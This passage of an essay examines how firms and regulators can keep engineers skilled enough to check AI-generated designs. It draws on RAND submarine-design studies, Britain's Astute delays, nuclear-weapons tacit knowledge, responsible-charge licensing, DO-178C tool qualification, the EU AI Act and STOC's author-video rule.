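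Whether workers can leave also affects whom a firm invests in. A firm whose workers can't leave spends most on the least skilled, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. Firms that compete for workers favour those who are already nearly as good as the AI, since involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill is worth more to these workers. A graduate engineer would therefore get less practice from firms that compete for workers than from an employer she couldn't leave.

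In one numerical example, one firm involves its workers fully and the other not at all. Because workers move between the firms, the second benefits from skill the first builds, and it earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the first. The AI fails 72 percent of the time at first, so the example shows that free-riding can be more profitable, but not that it usually is.

The model assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed, so it fits an engineer who takes over from a broken AI better than one who checks its designs. An AI that undersizes a beam appears to be working normally. If involving engineers helps them catch such errors, the firm benefits immediately and has more reason to involve them than the model implies. But the firm in the model counts only its own income. If a floor collapses, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in how the firm trained its engineers.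 Unless the firm expects to pay for that harm, it will probably spend too little on preventing it.

### Submarine designers with nothing to design

A government that buys most of what an industry designs has a stronger incentive to pay for rarely used skill, because it bears the delays and higher costs when that skill is lost. By the mid-2000s, the US Navy was about to have no new nuclear submarine being designed, for the first time since such submarines existed. It asked RAND, an American research organisation, whether to pay designers through the gap. RAND's study, *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), looked at the two shipyards that could lead the work and compared letting each yard's designers go and rebuilding the team later with keeping a core of them. The study assumed that the next design would start in 2014, take 15 years and require about 35 million hours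 of work.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Cost of the next design with that core | $2.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Cost of the next design without it | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Delay without it | about 3 years | about 7 years |

Keeping the core would save 10 percent overall at Electric Boat and 36 percent at Newport News. These numbers include people the yards needed anyway for remaining work, at least 400 at Electric Boat. RAND also recommended spending $30 million to $35 million a year on a group of the Navy's own designers.

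Rebuilding is expensive in this calculation because a yard can take on only so many recruits at once, and they work slowly at first. About a tenth of the technical skills take ten years on the job to develop. The design then finishes late, and RAND assumed that every 1 percent of delay adds 1 percent to the cost. It based that assumption on four earlier programmes, and in one of them costs grew twice as fast as the schedule. The shipyards supplied the data on hiring and productivity and would have received the money, so they had an interest in making a gap look costly.

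The estimate also assumes that the designers a yard keeps stay skilled. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of the study, call having to find suitable work for them an important drawback. The designers could improve the existing Virginia class or design submarines that nobody would build, but even doing both might not preserve their skills as well as a real new design. The team therefore preferred to start designing the next submarine early, in 2009, and spread the same work over 20 years. That would have saved a further 17 percent at Electric Boat and 22 percent at Newport News, though parts of the design might have been out of date when the first submarine was launched.

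Some submarine designers support boats already in service or under construction by examining and modifying existing drawings. Both shipyards believed that designers who did this for more than a year began to lose their proficiency at new design. The yards had not measured this, and an engineer may not need full design proficiency to review a drawing. But their belief is a reason not to count time spent correcting an AI's designs, which is similar work, as design practice.

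### What Britain lost before Astute

Britain had already had such a gap, which RAND describes in *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011). When the defence ministry signed the contract for the Astute class of submarines in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, Vanguard. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from over 13,000 to about 3,000. Surface ship work had kept some people employed in the meantime, but it gave them little practice with anything as densely packed as a submarine.

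By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. Britain turned to the United States, and about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat helped set up the design software, produce detailed drawings and plan construction. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

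Lost skill doesn't account for all of this. The company that won the contract had never designed a submarine, and the shipyard changed owners repeatedly. The contract contained about 13,000 technical requirements, some of which conflicted. The ministry had expected three-dimensional design software to save labour, but the software needed extensive adaptation and raised costs. Inflation was also higher than the contract assumed. RAND doesn't separate the effects of these causes, so the 53 percent can't be used to estimate the cost of rebuilding a design team.

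The programme is better evidence of what happens when a customer gives up its ability to check. To save money, the ministry handed responsibility for the design to the contractor and cut its staff at the shipyard from about 50 during the Vanguard programme to four. The contract paid the yard for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so the yard installed pipe and cable before the design was finished and later had to rip some out. With so few people on site, the ministry did not see how far behind the work was. It later increased its presence to more than 30. A firm that pays for AI-generated designs by the number delivered, with too few engineers to judge them, could make a similar mistake.

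Britain could also borrow experienced people because Electric Boat had kept designing submarines. If every firm in an industry stops practising design at about the same time, none of them will have a team to lend. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the ministry to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low, but RAND's later history says a gap in design work may be acceptable if the buyer understands its effects and includes rebuilding in its budget and schedule.

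### Can documents replace designers?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that written records can't replace practice, which a firm would therefore still have to pay for. They define tacit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. It passes between people who work together. If weapon design stopped and the last designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing, even with the old drawings.

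Even experts can underestimate how much of this knowledge a design needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the first atomic bomb, because the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously.

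A later episode gives some idea of what it costs to rebuild lost expertise. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a secret warhead material known as Fogbank. The agency responsible had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s, and nearly all the people who knew had left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the problems with Fogbank had added $69 million to the cost of a warhead programme and delayed it by at least a year. Better records would have helped, so the case supports writing things down as well as keeping people. It also concerns manufacturing, where a lost skill soon becomes obvious because the material comes out wrong, whereas engineers' loss of the ability to judge a design may go unnoticed until a bad one is built.

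In 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to keep nuclear weapon designers in practice. The program has the weapons laboratories exercise every step from concept to production and pass on direct experience to the next generation of designers. They can build and flight-test prototypes without adding a new weapon to the stockpile. The program has typically received tens of millions of dollars a year, well under 1 percent of US spending on developing and maintaining warheads.

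The low price is encouraging, but nobody can say how much skill it buys. The laboratories have also had real warheads to modernise, so their designers would have had some practice anyway. The prototypes stop short of a nuclear explosion, so a designer may never find out that part of a design would have failed. Engineers in most other fields can find out more clearly whether a practice design works. They can simulate a circuit the same day they design it, or load a bracket until it breaks.

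The submarine yards and the weapons laboratories each had a single customer, the government, that could pay to maintain rarely used skills. Programmers can rely on a small group of compiler specialists because everyone shares the same few compilers. Structural engineering firms have neither advantage. Their clients usually choose between many firms, partly on price, and can't easily see which ones have kept their engineers in practice. A rule that binds every firm would at least stop those that skip this upkeep from undercutting the rest.

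### Responsible charge

The strongest existing rule for American engineers is *responsible charge*. State laws generally require a licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of engineering work that affects the public, such as the design of a building, and to seal the drawings. The model law on which many states base their own defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers goes further, holding that an engineer who only reviews documents after somebody else has prepared them, without having been involved in the design, is not in responsible charge.

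Read strictly, this rules out a common way of using AI. If an engineer receives a finished frame design from an AI, then checks and seals it, she has done only the review. To be in responsible charge, she would have to make the main decisions herself, such as where the columns go and how the building resists wind, and direct the AI's work on the rest. Making those decisions would also give her some of the design practice that checking probably depends on.

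The society's ethics board applied the principle to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software to prepare design documents and given them only a cursory review. Some dimensions did not line up, and safety features were missing. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software as such.

States check engineers' competence mainly before licensing them. Candidates normally need an engineering degree and about four years' experience, and must pass two exams. After that, most states require some continuing education but do not test engineers again. A licensed engineer who hasn't sized a beam in ten years can still seal a design, whereas an airline pilot who hasn't made a landing in 90 days has to requalify. The four years of experience may also become weaker evidence of competence if graduates spend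 them approving AI-generated designs.

In practice, then, responsible charge mostly assigns blame, because licensing boards tend to look at how an engineer supervised a design only after a complaint or a failure. The threat of blame may make engineers more careful, but it can't restore a skill they have lost. The rule also covers only part of engineering, because most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. Chip designers and programmers rarely need a licence.

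### Qualifying the tool instead of the person

Aviation takes a different approach to software that helps to build aircraft systems. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, requires a firm to *qualify* a tool, or produce evidence that it can be trusted for that use, if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. The level of evidence required depends on the harm that a fault in the aircraft's software could do and on what the tool could get wrong. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the levels are:

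| Use of the tool | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, and nobody verifies the output | 1 (strictest) |
| Automates a check, and the firm also uses the result to drop other steps | 4 |
| Automates a check and replaces only that check | 5 |
| Does either job, but the firm fully verifies the output in another way | None needed |

A tool that writes code needs far stronger evidence than one that checks it, because it can put an error into the aircraft, while a checking tool can only miss an existing one. Likewise, under DO-254, the equivalent standard for electronic hardware such as custom chips, a firm doesn't have to qualify a design tool if it independently assesses the tool's output.

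Level 1 is roughly as demanding as the standard for the most critical flight software. The tool's developer has to state what the tool must do, trace those requirements through its code and test it thoroughly. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than code written to meet requirements. A firm that wants to use AI-written code in a critical aircraft system will therefore almost certainly have to verify the code instead of qualifying the model, as many firms already do with the output of compilers they haven't qualified.

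Tool qualification tests the competence of the tool. When people verify the output, DO-178C requires records of their reviews and, for the most critical software, a reviewer who did not write the code. It does not require a test of whether the reviewer can find a fault. It also allows a tool to provide this independence, so a firm could meet the requirement partly by qualifying an automated checker. That may be sensible if the checker is a proof tool and the requirements are right. Where a firm relies on human reviewers, a regulator could ask for evidence of their competence, such as how well they find deliberately planted faults.

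### The EU's competence requirement

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring what engineers need to verify AI-generated designs. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 adds that the system must allow those people to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. An organisation that breaks the oversight rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

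These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and operating critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The list doesn't include ordinary design software, so the Act probably doesn't require a competent overseer for an AI that designs the building housing a power grid's control room, though it may require one for an AI that helps control the grid.

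The Act also leaves "competence" undefined. An organisation might satisfy an inspector with a certificate from a half-day course, although courses have a poor record of reducing automation bias. Standards or court rulings may make the requirement more precise. Until then, organisations must appoint someone competent but have no way to show that they have done so. The requirement may matter most after an accident, when investigators ask who was responsible for oversight.

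### Making authors explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it requires this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public, with the authors' names attached.

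Publishing the names assigns blame, and the video is only a weak test of competence. An author can read aloud a script written by an AI, and viewers can't question the author. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand very little. Submissions have also risen despite the rule. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous meetings, although there might have been even more without the rule.

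For engineers, the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be a stronger version, because an outside expert can ask questions. A client could require them by contract without waiting for a new law, and an insurer could offer lower premiums to firms that hold them. A client could choose a few designs at random after sign-off, since spending an hour on every simple part would be excessive. Engineers would then have to be ready to explain any design they had signed off.
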